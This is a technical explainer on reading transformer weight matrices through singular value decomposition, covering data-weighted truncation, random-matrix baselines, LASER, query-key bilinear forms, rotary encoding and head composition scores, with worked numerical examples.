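The ordinary truncated SVD counts all input directions equally. To count inputs as they actually occur, we can instead look for the rank-k matrix B that minimises the average of ‖Wx − Bx‖² over a dataset. Let C be the second-moment matrix of the inputs, which is the average of xxᵀ, and let C^½ be the symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues whose square is C. Then

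average of ‖(W − B)x‖² = ‖(W − B)C^½‖² = ‖WC^½ − BC^½‖²

where the last two expressions sum squared entries. The best choice of BC^½ is therefore the truncated SVD of WC^½, and multiplying it by the inverse of C^½ gives B. In the example, C^½ is diag(0.01, 1) and WC^½ is diag(0.1, 1), which puts the two directions in the right order.

Each singular value of WC^½ is the root-mean-square size of the output along one writing direction. The writing directions are still orthogonal, but the reading directions become C^(−½)vᵢ, which are generally not orthogonal. The inputs' dot products with these reading directions are uncorrelated if the inputs have mean zero.

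The drawback is that the result now depends on a dataset as well as on the weights. Suppose the inputs have a standard deviation of 0.01 along the first axis in English prose but 1 in computer code. On prose alone, the first axis has a weighted strength of 0.1. If 1% of the dataset is code, its weighted strength rises to about 1.005, exceeding that of the second axis. A direction that never occurs in the dataset has a weighted strength of zero, and C then has no inverse.

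Data weighting also measures only the size of a matrix's output. If the next layer reads nothing but the first axis, the first direction is the important one after all. Sreeram, Maalouf and colleagues (2025), in *Compress to Impress*, therefore use the loss L to decide which matrices to truncate. If G is the gradient of L with respect to W, changing σᵢ alone changes the loss at the rate

∂L/∂σᵢ = uᵢᵀGvᵢ

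A positive rate means that weakening the direction slightly would lower the loss. The method as written prunes directions where the rate is negative, which is the reverse of what the formula implies. The rate also describes only small changes, so it may not predict the effect of removing a direction entirely. *Low-Rank Compression of Language Models via Differentiable Rank Selection* (2025) instead learns which directions to keep, and reports that this worked better than keeping those with the largest singular values when compressing Llama 2 7B to 80% of its size.

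### What an untrained spectrum looks like

Even a matrix of random numbers has large and small singular values. If an m × n matrix, with m no larger than n, has independent entries with mean zero and standard deviation s, and both dimensions are large, almost all its singular values lie between

s(√n − √m) and s(√n + √m)

A randomly initialized weight matrix has a spread of singular values before it has learned anything. The Marchenko–Pastur law from random-matrix theory describes how these values are distributed. If the entries are independent with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02, the singular values of a 768 × 3072 matrix run from 0.55 to 1.66, and those of a 768 × 768 matrix run from almost 0 to 1.11.

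Researchers usually read a trained matrix's singular values outside the limits as signs of learning and those inside as left over from the random start. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) compared BERT, a 410-million-parameter Pythia model and Llama 3.1 8B with this baseline. They set s from the entries of each trained matrix, because weight decay had shrunk some matrices as a whole. Query, key and value matrices had many singular values above the upper limit. Most attention-output matrices stayed close to the random prediction, while several MLP matrices differed from it among both the largest and smallest singular values.

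To check that these departures reflect the data, they compared each right singular vector with the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix of the layer's inputs and recorded the largest dot product. In one of BERT's MLP matrices, the largest dot product exceeded 0.5 for singular directions at both ends of the spectrum. For a random direction in 768 dimensions, the largest of the 768 dot products would be only about 0.12. The match shows that the matrix has adapted to its inputs, but it does not show whether the inputs vary a lot or a little along the matching direction.

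A spectrum that fits the random prediction is weak evidence that a matrix has learned nothing. Rotating a random matrix leaves its singular values unchanged, so training could in principle change all of a matrix's singular directions without affecting its spectrum. The directions that look random can also matter to the rest of the network. Staats and colleagues trained one small image classifier normally and another in a way that kept its weights close to their starting values. Removing the 20% of singular directions with the smallest singular values hardly affected the normal network but clearly reduced the other's accuracy. They suggest that later layers can come to depend on small details of the signal that a nearly random matrix passes on.

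### Small singular values that matter

Staats and colleagues also removed singular directions from Pythia. They chose one type of matrix, such as the query matrices, set a tenth of its singular values to zero in every layer, and measured how much perplexity rose on a collection of books. Removing the largest tenth raised perplexity the most for every type of matrix. In query, key and value matrices, the increase then shrank as they removed smaller singular values. In the two MLP matrices, however, removing the smallest tenth raised perplexity more than removing a tenth from the middle.

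Staats and colleagues attribute this to the matrices' shape. An untrained square matrix has many singular values near zero, so its weakest directions contribute almost nothing to the output, and this remains true after training. When one side of a matrix is four times as long as the other, as in most MLP layers, even the weakest direction starts with a third of the strength of the strongest. Training can then lower a singular value to reduce one direction's strength relative to the others. That direction can still produce a large output if the inputs vary a lot along it, like the second axis in the opening example.

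### Truncation that raises accuracy

Removing weak singular directions can also improve a model's answers. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) introduced layer-selective rank reduction (LASER) in *The Truth is in There*. LASER replaces a single weight matrix with its truncated SVD. For each task, they tried the MLP matrices in every layer at several ranks, picked the best version on 20% of the data and tested it on the other 80%. The table shows accuracy before and after the replacement, the layer changed (counting from zero) and the share of the full rank kept.

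| Task | GPT-J (28 layers) | Layer, rank kept | Llama 2 7B (32 layers) | Layer, rank kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts (CounterFact) | 13.1 → 24.0 | 27, 1% | 35.6 → 37.6 | 28, 5% |
| Facts (WikidataQA) | 51.8 → 65.9 | 27, 1% | 59.5 → 62.0 | 27, 1% |
| Multi-step questions (HotPotQA) | 19.6 → 19.5 | 27, 10% | 16.5 → 17.2 | 27, 20% |
| True or false claims (FEVER) | 50.2 → 56.2 | 24, 1% | 59.3 → 64.5 | 30, 20% |
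| Gender from a biography | 70.9 → 97.5 | 14, 1% | 75.5 → 88.4 | 24, 1% |
| Epistemic reasoning | 37.1 → 38.3 | 26, 1% | 44.8 → 63.4 | 28, 1% |

For GPT-J, 1% of the full rank is about 40 of 4,096 directions, although a caption in the paper gives 4 for CounterFact. The gains came mostly from late layers. On CounterFact, truncating the MLP matrices of early layers hurt performance, and truncating attention matrices had little effect.

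The gains from truncation do not show that weak singular directions are mostly noise. Sharma and colleagues got a similar gain on CounterFact without an SVD, by setting the smallest entries of a matrix to zero. Removing the layer entirely could also beat leaving it intact, though truncating it worked better. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from weakening a late MLP layer that interferes with answering these particular questions. Truncation also made the models slightly worse at predicting text, the task they were trained on. Truncating an MLP input matrix raised GPT-J's perplexity from 4.8 to 5.0.

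GPT-J's gain on epistemic reasoning may not reflect better reasoning. The task is a choice between two answers, and GPT-J's original score of 37.1% is worse than guessing. Sreeram and colleagues, one of whom also worked on LASER, repeated the search but used only 100 random examples to choose the truncation. GPT-J's score after truncation was 62.6%, compared with LASER's 38.3%, and other versions of their method reached 62.9%. Since 37.1 and 62.9 add up to 100, the model may have switched from always giving one answer to always giving the other. RoBERTa, an unrelated model, also started at exactly 37.1%. The CounterFact result is better supported, because several variants of the search again reached about 24%.

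### Why a weak direction can hurt

On questions that GPT-J answered correctly only after LASER was applied, its original answer was often a common word such as "the" or "of". *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (Chen, Bruna and Bietti, 2024) reports the same pattern in a one-billion-parameter Pythia model. After "Madrid is located in", the intact model gave "the" a probability of 0.499 and "Spain" 0.079. Truncating the MLP weights lowered the probability of "the" to 0.027 and raised that of "Spain" to 0.300. Both answers are grammatical, and the intact model does predict "Spain" if the prompt ends with "in the country of".

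Chen and colleagues use a small associative memory to explain how the generic word can end up in the weakest singular direction. The memory must link each input to its own output, but in some training examples a generic word replaces the correct output. Suppose the inputs are "France" and "Spain", and "the" replaces the capital a quarter of the time. Partway through training, the matrix of logits might be:

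| | France | Spain |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 2 | −2.9 |
| Madrid | −2.9 | 2 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.9 |

For France, this gives "Paris" a probability of about 0.75 and "the" about 0.25, which matches the training data. The matrix has two singular directions:

- One has strength 4.9. It reads the difference between the countries, (1, −1), and writes (1, −1, 0), which favours one capital over the other.
- The other has strength 1.56. It reads what the countries share, (1, 1), and writes (−1, −1, 2), which favours "the" over both capitals.

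The stronger direction remains stronger because the wrong capital never appears as a target, so training keeps pushing that capital's probability towards zero. Training only has to bring the probability of "the" to a quarter.

Whether the weaker direction is useful depends on the task. Removing it raises the probability of "Paris" to 0.91 and lowers that of "the" to 0.08, which would help on a quiz about capitals but raises the average loss on the training data from 0.57 to 0.70. Weighting by the data would not change the order of the two directions, because both countries are equally common.

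The benefit can also disappear when the prompt includes more worked examples. Chen and colleagues tested truncation on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With one example in the prompt, truncation raised the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-3 from 56.0% to 66.1% and that of Llama 3.1 8B from 44.7% to 46.1%. With eight examples, it lowered Phi-3's accuracy from 82.7% to 82.3% and Llama's from 56.0% to 53.8%.

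These results are compatible with those of Staats and colleagues. LASER changes one matrix, chosen because truncating it helps on a particular task. Staats and colleagues changed every layer at once and measured how well the model predicted ordinary text. LASER also made those predictions slightly worse.

Staats and colleagues suggest instead that small singular values matter mainly after fine-tuning (further training on a specific task). They fine-tuned BERT on BoolQ, a yes-or-no question dataset. Removing the weakest tenth of singular directions before fine-tuning barely affected the final accuracy, but removing them afterwards reduced it sharply. They warn that truncating a model after safety training could undo that training, though they did not test this. Fine-tuning cannot be the whole explanation, because the weakest MLP directions mattered in Pythia even without fine-tuning.

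### The map a model applies to one input

The rank of a model's weights also differs from the rank of the map it applies to a particular input. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) computes such a map for several open models, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. The method works because each operation in these models can be written as A(x)x, where the matrix A(x) depends on the input x. If we freeze every A(x) at its value for one input, the whole model becomes linear.

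The Swish function, which some MLP layers use, shows how this works. It multiplies x by sigmoid(x), a number between 0 and 1. At x = 2, sigmoid(x) is 0.881 and the output is 1.76. Freezing the sigmoid leaves the linear map 0.881x, which gives exactly 1.76 at x = 2. The ordinary derivative there is 1.09, and multiplying it by 2 gives 2.18, which is wrong. Golden also freezes the attention weights and the scale factors in the normalisation steps. The model's final vector is then

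y = J₁x₁ + J₂x₂ + … + Jₙxₙ

where xᵢ is the embedding of token i and Jᵢ is the frozen map for that token. The sum matches the real output to within a relative error of 10⁻¹³.

These maps have very few large singular values. Golden found that the map for the first token had a stable rank of 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B, averaged over 100 short phrases. A map with a stable rank this low can still have many small singular values.

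The exact match doesn't explain the low rank, because many different maps reproduce the same output. For a single token, the rank-one matrix yxᵀ/‖x‖² also sends x to y exactly. There is more reason to think Golden's map describes the computation, because it follows the model's own steps, but constructing it still involves a choice. Where a layer multiplies two functions of the input, one could treat either as constant, and the resulting maps would differ. Each map is also exact only for the input that produced it, and Golden notes that the map can change drastically between nearby inputs.

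A nearly rank-one map can come from layers whose weights are not low-rank. Suppose each of 28 layers multiplies its input by diag(1.2, 1). Each layer has a stable rank of 1.69 out of a possible 2. Together they multiply the first axis by 1.2²⁸ ≈ 165 and the second by 1, so the combined map has a stable rank of 1.00004. Golden's measurements show a similar pattern. The stable rank of the map from the input to a given layer falls steadily with depth, while the stable rank of individual layers' maps has a large peak near the end of the model.

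Different inputs can also use different parts of the weights. Imagine an MLP layer with 100 neurons, each of which reads from its own axis, writes to its own axis and outputs zero unless the value it reads is positive. An input pointing in the positive direction along one axis activates only one neuron, so the frozen map for that input has rank one. But the weight matrices have rank 100, and if they were truncated to rank one, the layer could respond to only one of the 100 inputs of this kind.

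## Attention scores as a bilinear form

Golden's maps hold each head's attention weights fixed, so they cannot show why a head attends to one token rather than another. That depends on the scores that enter the softmax. A score, rᵀΩs, is a bilinear form, meaning that it is linear in each of its two inputs, the query token's vector r and the key token's vector s. Doubling either vector therefore doubles the score.

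### One score, term by term

Replacing Ω by its SVD gives

rᵀΩs = σ₁(u₁·r)(v₁·s) + σ₂(u₂·r)(v₂·s) + …

with at most 64 terms in GPT-2 small. A term is large only if the query token has a component along uₖ and the key token has a component along its partner vₖ. If either dot product is zero, the term contributes nothing.

Imagine a residual stream with three axes, which stand for "first name", "title" and "family". Let Ω have the rows (0, 4, 0), (0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2). Its first singular direction, with strength 4, pairs a name in the query token with a title in the key token. The other, with strength 2, pairs family with family. In "visited Aunt Sally", suppose the token "Sally" has the vector (1, 0, 0.5) and attends to itself and the two words before it:

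| Key token | Vector | Name–title term | Family–family term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| visited | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Aunt | (0, 1, 1) | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Sally | (1, 0, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Leaving out GPT-2's division by √64, the softmax gives "Aunt" 98.2% of the attention, "Sally" 1.1% and "visited" 0.7%.

A term is also positive when both dot products are negative. If the query token had −1 on the name axis and the key token had −1 on the title axis, the first term would again be 4. Anyone who labels a singular direction therefore has to check which signs occur in real text.

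### What the scores leave undetermined

Ω is a product of two matrices, so many different pairs of W_Q and W_K give the same scores. Replacing W_Q by RW_Q and W_K by R⁻ᵀW_K leaves Ω unchanged for any invertible 64 × 64 matrix R, because Rᵀ and R⁻ᵀ (the transpose of R's inverse) cancel. R could multiply one row of W_Q by ten or replace every row with a mixture of all 64, so a single row of W_Q means nothing by itself. Weight decay removes some of this freedom because it favours factors with W_QW_Qᵀ = W_KW_Kᵀ, but applying the same rotation to the 64 rows of both matrices preserves that condition.

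Even Ω is not fully determined by the head's behaviour. Adding the same number c to all of a query's scores multiplies every exponential in the softmax by eᶜ, which cancels when the softmax divides by their sum. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) uses this fact to argue that the average of all token vectors has little effect on how one interprets attention. Only differences between scores matter:

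ln(a₁/a₂) = rᵀΩ(s₁ − s₂)

In the example, "Aunt" scores 4.5 higher than "Sally", so it receives e^4.5 ≈ 90 times as much attention. If every key token had the same value on the family axis, the family–family term would add the same amount to every score and would not change the attention weights, however large it was.

This means we can add any matrix abᵀ to Ω without changing the attention weights, provided that bᵀs is the same for every key token. In GPT-2, the vector of ones is one such b. The normalisation step subtracts the mean of each vector's 768 entries, so the entries that reach the head sum to zero (once we fold the step's own constants into the neighbouring weights), and bᵀs is zero for every token. Adding 100 to every entry in one row of Ω would therefore create a large singular value without changing any score. We can prevent this by subtracting each row's mean from its entries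 before taking the SVD.

### Symmetric and antisymmetric parts

Both tokens' vectors lie in the same space, so the tokens can swap roles as query and key. Like any square matrix, Ω is the sum of a symmetric part S = ½(Ω + Ωᵀ) and an antisymmetric part A = ½(Ω − Ωᵀ). When two tokens swap roles, S contributes the same amount to the score, while A's contribution changes sign. In the example, "Sally" attends to "Aunt" with a score of 5, but a later "Aunt" with the same vector would attend to "Sally" with a score of 1. S contributes 3 to both scores, and A contributes 2 to the first and −2 to the second. Because rᵀAr is zero for any vector r, a token's score with itself depends only on S.

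*The underlying structures of self-attention* (Saponati, Sager et al., 2025) connects this split to the way a model is trained. The paper shows that each time a model uses token j to help predict token i, the update to the query–key matrix includes a multiple of xᵢxⱼᵀ, where xᵢ and xⱼ are the two tokens' vectors. Models such as BERT learn to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides, so the same pair also contributes a similar multiple of xⱼxᵢᵀ, and the sum is nearly symmetric. GPT-style models predict each token only from earlier ones, so the second contribution is missing.

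To test this, they computed a symmetry score for dozens of public models. The score is meant to be (‖S‖² − ‖A‖²) / ‖Ω‖², which is 1 for a symmetric matrix and −1 for an antisymmetric one. The formula in the paper has an extra factor of 2, which would give a symmetric matrix a score of 2 instead of the stated 1, so the published values may be twice what they should be, though their order would be the same. The table gives medians across layers, along with a second measure, "directionality".

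| Model | Predicts from | Symmetry | Directionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | both sides | 0.77 | −0.79 |
| BERT-base | both sides | 0.51 | −0.08 |
| RoBERTa-large | both sides | 0.47 | −0.06 |
| ModernBERT-base | both sides | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| GPT-2 | earlier text | 0.15 | −0.58 |
| Llama 2 7B | earlier text | 0.12 | −0.26 |
| Llama 2 70B | earlier text | 0.02 | −0.24 |
| Mistral 7B | earlier text | 0.00 | −0.58 |

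The symmetry scores fit the prediction, but a score near zero is hard to interpret because a large random matrix and a matrix containing only a single one-way rule, such as the name–title direction, both score about zero. The example matrix as a whole scores (12 − 8) / 20 = 0.2.

Directionality compares the unusually large rows of the matrix with the unusually large columns, and is −1 if only columns stand out. Despite its name, it does not measure the antisymmetric part. A large column means one coordinate of the key token's vector strongly affects the scores. Rotating the residual stream would change directionality but not the symmetry score, so directionality depends on the choice of coordinates as well as on the head. It also separates the two groups less cleanly than the symmetry score does. BERT-tiny has the most negative value in the table, and the paper lists Llama 3 8B twice, with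 values of −0.65 and 0.01.

Saponati and colleagues also use one matrix per layer, the sum of Ω over all the heads, although no head computes its scores with that sum. Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys. Llama 2 7B does not, and its symmetry score is closer to GPT-2's. Some of the near-zero scores may therefore come from the shared keys rather than the training objective.

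Their training experiments avoid this problem. They trained the same 12-layer architecture both ways on three datasets, and each time the version that predicts from both sides became more symmetric. They then started some of the two-sided models with W_K equal to W_Q, which makes Ω symmetric. On Wikipedia, this lowered the final loss from 0.984 to 0.812 for a four-layer model, but only from 0.256 to 0.247 for a 12-layer model. On Jigsaw, a smaller collection of online comments, the 12-layer model's loss rose from 1.419 to 1.430.

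### Biases

In GPT-2, the query and key also include constant vectors, or biases, so they are W_Q r + b_Q and W_K s + b_K. Multiplying out the dot product gives

rᵀΩs + b_QᵀW_K s + rᵀW_Qᵀb_K + b_Qᵀb_K

The last two terms are the same for every key token, so they cancel in the softmax and the key bias has no effect on attention. The second term gives some key tokens higher scores than others, regardless of the query.

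Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, fold all four terms into one matrix by adding a coordinate that always equals 1 to each token's vector. In the notation used here, the score is then (1, r)ᵀΩ′(1, s), where

| Ω′ | constant 1 | s |
|---|---|---|
| **constant 1** | b_Qᵀb_K | b_QᵀW_K |
| **r** | W_Qᵀb_K | Ω |

For GPT-2 small, Ω′ is a 769 × 769 matrix, but its rank is still at most 64. Ahmad and colleagues take its SVD and treat the singular directions as candidate functions of the head.

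The largest singular component of Ω′ can have no effect on attention. Suppose b_Qᵀb_K is 100, the two mixed blocks are zero, and the largest singular value of Ω is 4. The largest singular value of Ω′ is then 100, and its singular vectors lie along the constant coordinate on both sides. Removing this component changes no attention weight. Setting the first column of Ω′ to zero before the SVD would prevent this problem. The size of the added coordinate is also arbitrary. Using 10 instead of 1, and rescaling the biases to match, would describe the same head but generally give different singular vectors.

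### Rotary position encoding

GPT-2 adds information about a token's position to its embedding, so position is part of r and s, and a single Ω accounts for it. ALiBi lowers the attention score by an amount proportional to the distance between the tokens, which leaves Ω unchanged. Llama and many other recent models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which *On attention heads and bilinear forms* (2026) classifies as placing all the positional information in the bilinear term.

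RoPE groups the entries of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. With a head dimension of 64 and the usual constant of 10,000 given in *AdaRoPE* (2026), pair f rotates by 10,000^(−2f/64) radians per token, where f runs from 0 to 31. The fastest pair completes a full rotation every 6.3 tokens and the slowest about every 47,000.

Let Rᵢ be the rotation applied at the query's position i, and Rⱼ the one at the key's position j. The score becomes

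(RᵢW_Q r)ᵀ(RⱼW_K s) = rᵀW_QᵀR_τW_K s, with τ = j − i

because RᵢᵀRⱼ depends only on the relative position τ. *Performance-Efficiency Tradeoffs in Transformers* (2025) gives the same derivation and notes that the head has a separate interaction matrix for each relative position.

These matrices can be very different from each other. Take a head with a single pair and let W_Q and W_K both be diag(2, 1). As τ changes, the matrix W_QᵀR_τW_K passes through the following forms:

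| Rotation of the pair | Rows of the matrix | Singular values | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (4, 0), (0, 1) | 4, 1 | symmetric |
| quarter turn | (0, −2), (2, 0) | 2, 2 | antisymmetric |
| half turn | (−4, 0), (0, −1) | 4, 1 | symmetric, sign reversed |

The attention score between two identical tokens is positive with no rotation, zero after a quarter turn, and negative after a half turn, so no single SVD describes such a head. The symmetry scores that Saponati and colleagues report for Llama and Mistral apply only to the unrotated matrix.

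Because R_τ is invertible, the head reads the same subspace of the query token and the same subspace of the key token at every distance. Only the pairing between them changes. The slowest pair turns by less than one degree over 100 tokens, so the part of Ω that passes through the slow pairs is nearly constant over short distances. *Performance-Efficiency Tradeoffs in Transformers* truncates W_Q and W_K separately instead of their product. Rotations do not change lengths, so the resulting error has a bound that holds at all distances.

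Rotary encoding also reduces the freedom in W_Q and W_K. The matrix R now cancels only if its transpose commutes with all the rotations, so it can rotate and rescale each pair but cannot mix pairs. That leaves 64 free numbers per head, down from 4,096. In every equivalent description of the head, each pair of rows in W_Q then carries the part of the score that varies with distance at one particular frequency. Key biases also start to matter, because b_QᵀR_τb_K varies with the key's position.

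### Singular-vector pairs in vision transformers

In *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024) proposed using the singular vectors of Ω as pairs of interacting features. Earlier researchers had tried to interpret matching rows of W_Q and W_K in language models as pairs, even though rows are arbitrary in a head without rotary encoding. A vision transformer splits an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. Pan, Philip and colleagues studied 16 vision transformers from six families and asked whether patches attend to similar or different patches.

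For each singular direction, they computed the cosine uₖ·vₖ. If it is 1, a patch with this direction attends to other patches with the same direction. If it is 0, the patch attends to something unrelated, and if it is negative, to something opposite. They then averaged the cosines in each head, weighting them by singular value:

Σσₖ(uₖ·vₖ) / Σσₖ

The numerator equals the sum of Ω's diagonal entries, which is also the sum of its eigenvalues. In the "Aunt Sally" example, the average is (4 × 0 + 2 × 1) / 6 = 1/3.

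This average was high in early layers and fell with depth, reaching zero in the middle layers of some models. In several models, including the self-supervised DINO family, it rose again near the end.

Pan and colleagues compared this with where patches attend in 2,001 photographs, each showing one odd object among a group of similar ones. In most models, patches in early layers attended mainly to the same kind of object, while later layers shifted attention to the background and to other objects. SimMIM, a model trained to reconstruct hidden pixels, was an exception. Attention to the same kind of object increased in its late layers, but not after the model was fine-tuned on image classification. The cosines showed the same exception and the same change after fine-tuning. This agreement between two very different measurements suggests that the cosines reflect more than the choice of algebra.

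The comparison is between averages, though, and does not show what any single singular direction does. Weighting by singular value also assumes that stronger directions have more influence on attention, which need not be true. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) measures how strongly real images engage each of the 64 singular directions per head, and provides some support for this assumption. In a vision transformer trained with labels, a few of the top directions accounted for most of the interaction. Pan and colleagues also omit the biases on the grounds that they do not depend on the input, but the term b_QᵀW_K s does depend on the key token.

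### Splitting a score into pairs of features

The SVD finds pairs of directions from the weights alone, but it does not show what they represent, and they may not match single features. Franco and colleagues prove that they match under certain conditions. Another approach is to find the features from data first, then examine how Ω combines them.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, do this for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They train sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, so each token's vector becomes a sum of features, a constant bias and an error that the autoencoder fails to capture. If feature fᵢ has strength aᵢ in the query token and fⱼ has strength cⱼ in the key token, then

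rᵀΩs = Σᵢⱼ aᵢcⱼ(fᵢᵀΩfⱼ) + terms that involve a bias or an error

The sum is exact because it includes the errors. If each token has 50 active features, the sum includes 2,500 feature pairs, while the SVD of a GPT-2 head gives at most 64 terms. Kamath and colleagues rank the sum's terms by size and examine the largest.

One of Kamath and colleagues' prompts is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The heads that carry "Sally" to the end of the prompt attend to it because it is a name and, more specifically, the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the key side, only in the score calculations of a selected 3–10% of heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. Other heads seem to compensate when some stop attending. With the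 attention patterns of the other heads frozen, the same effect required changing fewer than half as many heads.

When the aunt is called "Mary Sue" and the prompt ends with "Aunt Mary", two feature pairs raise the score independently. "Mary" in the query matches "token after 'Mary'" in the key, and "name of aunt or uncle" in the query matches the same feature in the key. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt or uncle", are weak. A rank-one matrix could not produce this pattern, because its score is a single product, such as (α₁ + α₂)(β₁ + β₂), in which the cross terms α₁β₂ and α₂β₁ appear whenever both matching terms do. The interaction therefore has rank at least two. Kamath and colleagues also found several further pairs that contribute to the score, including a query-side bias that favours names in general.

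Kamath and colleagues also asked the model whether a banana is yellow, and whether it is red. One set of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, and another set does so when they clash. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one on the query side of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also distinguish "18+5=23" from the false "18+6=23". The researchers had expected the model to work out the banana's colour first and then compare it with the colour in the question, but found no clear evidence of this.

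This difference is partly visible in the weights alone, since the eigenvalues of Ω tend to be positive in the heads that respond to a fit and negative in those that respond to a clash. An eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue has a positive score with itself, so a head with mostly positive eigenvalues tends to attend to tokens like the query token. Pan and colleagues measured something similar, since the numerator of their average is the sum of the eigenvalues. But many heads could have positive eigenvalues, and researchers needed prompts, features and interventions to discover that these heads help to check statements.

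The autoencoders' faults also affect this method. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, Kamath and colleagues found that certain heads attend to an answer because it carries "correct answer" features, but they could not fully trace how the model computes those features because the error terms were large. The method also explains the score of one key token at a time, whereas attention depends on how that score compares with all the others. A large term could be nearly the same for every key token and so have almost no effect. For models with rotary encoding, the calculation must use the matrix for the distance between the two tokens.

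*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) also uses data but works directly with the space of queries and keys. It looks for low-rank subspaces in which matching features in the query and key produce high scores. In large language models, it finds such subspaces for categories of meaning and for binding, which is how a model represents which items belong together.

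### What the weights and the data each supply

In each term aᵢcⱼ(fᵢᵀΩfⱼ), the factor fᵢᵀΩfⱼ is the effect of a feature pair if it occurs, and aᵢcⱼ depends on how strongly the pair occurs in a particular text. As with singular values, ranking by weights alone can put a pair first that hardly ever occurs. But a rare pair could matter a great deal in a prompt that contains it, and a study of ordinary text would probably miss it.

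*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reports both a static interaction strength and a data-dependent one for query and key components that often span several heads. Even the bracketed number depends partly on data when the features come from an autoencoder, because a different training dataset could produce different features. The SVD of Ω avoids this dependence, but it includes directions that never occur in real inputs.

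The choice of data also affects how researchers label a head. The Transformer Circuits Thread article on HeadVis, a visualisation tool, warns that heads can behave quite differently on broad data than on specific datasets. HeadVis therefore shows low-rank projections of a head alongside feature attributions and attention patterns. Kamath and colleagues likewise name each head for its role in the prompt they are studying, but do not expect it to play only that role elsewhere.

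## Subspaces through which attention heads pass information

A query–key matrix can match only features that are already in the token vectors. Some are present in the embeddings, and earlier layers write the others. Elhage and colleagues therefore treat the residual stream as a communication channel. A later head can use an earlier head's output if that output has a component in the subspace the later head reads and nothing in between has cancelled that component.

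### Query, key and value composition

Each head in GPT-2 small reads from a 64-dimensional subspace at the attended token, spanned by the right singular vectors of its output–value matrix W_OV. It writes to a 64-dimensional subspace at the query token, spanned by the left singular vectors.

Suppose an earlier head with output–value matrix A has attended to a token with vector x and added Ax to the stream. A later head has query–key matrix Ω and output–value matrix B. Elhage and colleagues distinguish three ways in which Ax can affect the later head:

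| Kind | Ax is part of | What it changes | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query composition | the query token's vector | which tokens the head attends to | AᵀΩ |
| Key composition | a key token's vector | how much attention that token receives | ΩA |
| Value composition | the attended token's vector | what the head copies | BA |

With query composition, for instance, the later head's score gains the term (Ax)ᵀΩs = xᵀ(AᵀΩ)s.

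Key composition makes induction heads possible. These heads continue repeated sequences, for example by predicting "Potter" after a second "Harry" when "Harry Potter" appeared earlier in the text. First, a previous-token head records in the vector for "Potter" that "Harry" came before it. At the second "Harry", the induction head's query matches this information, so the head attends to "Potter" and copies it.

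The indirect-object circuit uses the other two kinds of composition. Duplicate-token heads pass information to inhibition heads through value composition, and inhibition heads pass information to name movers through query composition.

### The composition score and its chance level

The composition score measures how well the two matrices fit together:

‖BA‖ / (‖B‖ ‖A‖)

As before, ‖A‖² is the sum of A's squared entries. AᵀΩ replaces BA for query composition, and ΩA replaces it for key composition. In both cases, Ω replaces B in the denominator.

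Let B have singular values βᵢ and reading directions vᵢ, and let A have singular values αⱼ and writing directions uⱼ. The forum post *formalizing composition* shows that

‖BA‖² = Σᵢⱼ βᵢ²αⱼ²(vᵢ·uⱼ)²

If the two matrices have random orientations in 768 dimensions, (vᵢ·uⱼ)² averages 1/768, because the squared components of a unit vector along 768 orthogonal axes add up to 1. The sum then averages ‖B‖²‖A‖²/768, so the score is about 1/√768 ≈ 0.036. This chance level does not depend on the rank or spectrum of either matrix.

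A unit vector in a 768-dimensional space has on average 64/768 ≈ 0.083 of its squared length in a random 64-dimensional subspace. Every head's output therefore reaches every later head to some extent, even without a learned connection.

The score can be far below 1 even when A writes to exactly the subspace that B reads. For example, if each matrix has 64 equal singular values, the score is 1/√64 = 0.125. The forum post describes an alternative by Nick Turner and Jack Strand, who instead divide by the square root of Σβᵢ²αᵢ², which gives a score of 1 in this case.

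Elhage and colleagues subtract the composition score expected for random matrices before they compare heads. In a two-layer model without MLPs, they at first found only key composition, between one previous-token head and the induction heads. A bug had distorted these scores. Their code moved a matrix from one end of a product to the other, which leaves the eigenvalues unchanged but can change the sum of squared entries used in the scores. In the corrected scores, the same key composition remained, but two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

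### Single directions in GPT-2 small

Whole-matrix scores are too noisy to be useful in GPT-2 small. Merullo and colleagues computed them for pairs of heads already known to interact, and these pairs did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

We would expect this if heads communicate through only a few directions. The square of the whole-matrix score is a weighted average of the squared scores of A's singular directions. If all 64 directions have equal strength, and one scores 0.3 while the other 63 each score 0.036, the whole matrix scores only 0.052.

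Merullo and colleagues therefore scored each singular direction of the earlier head separately. Direction 2 of inhibition head 8.6 (written 8.6.2, counting from zero) scored five standard deviations above the head's average against name mover 9.9. The other inhibition heads each had one dominant direction too. Duplicate-token head 3.0 had two directions that scored far higher than the rest against an inhibition head.

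To test whether the directions matter, Merullo and colleagues set the singular values of W_OV to zero one at a time. They measured an "inhibition score", which is head 9.9's attention to the remaining name minus its attention to the first mention of the repeated name. Removing the highest-scoring direction from a single head generally lowered the score by 7–14%, but doing so in head 7.3 had little effect.

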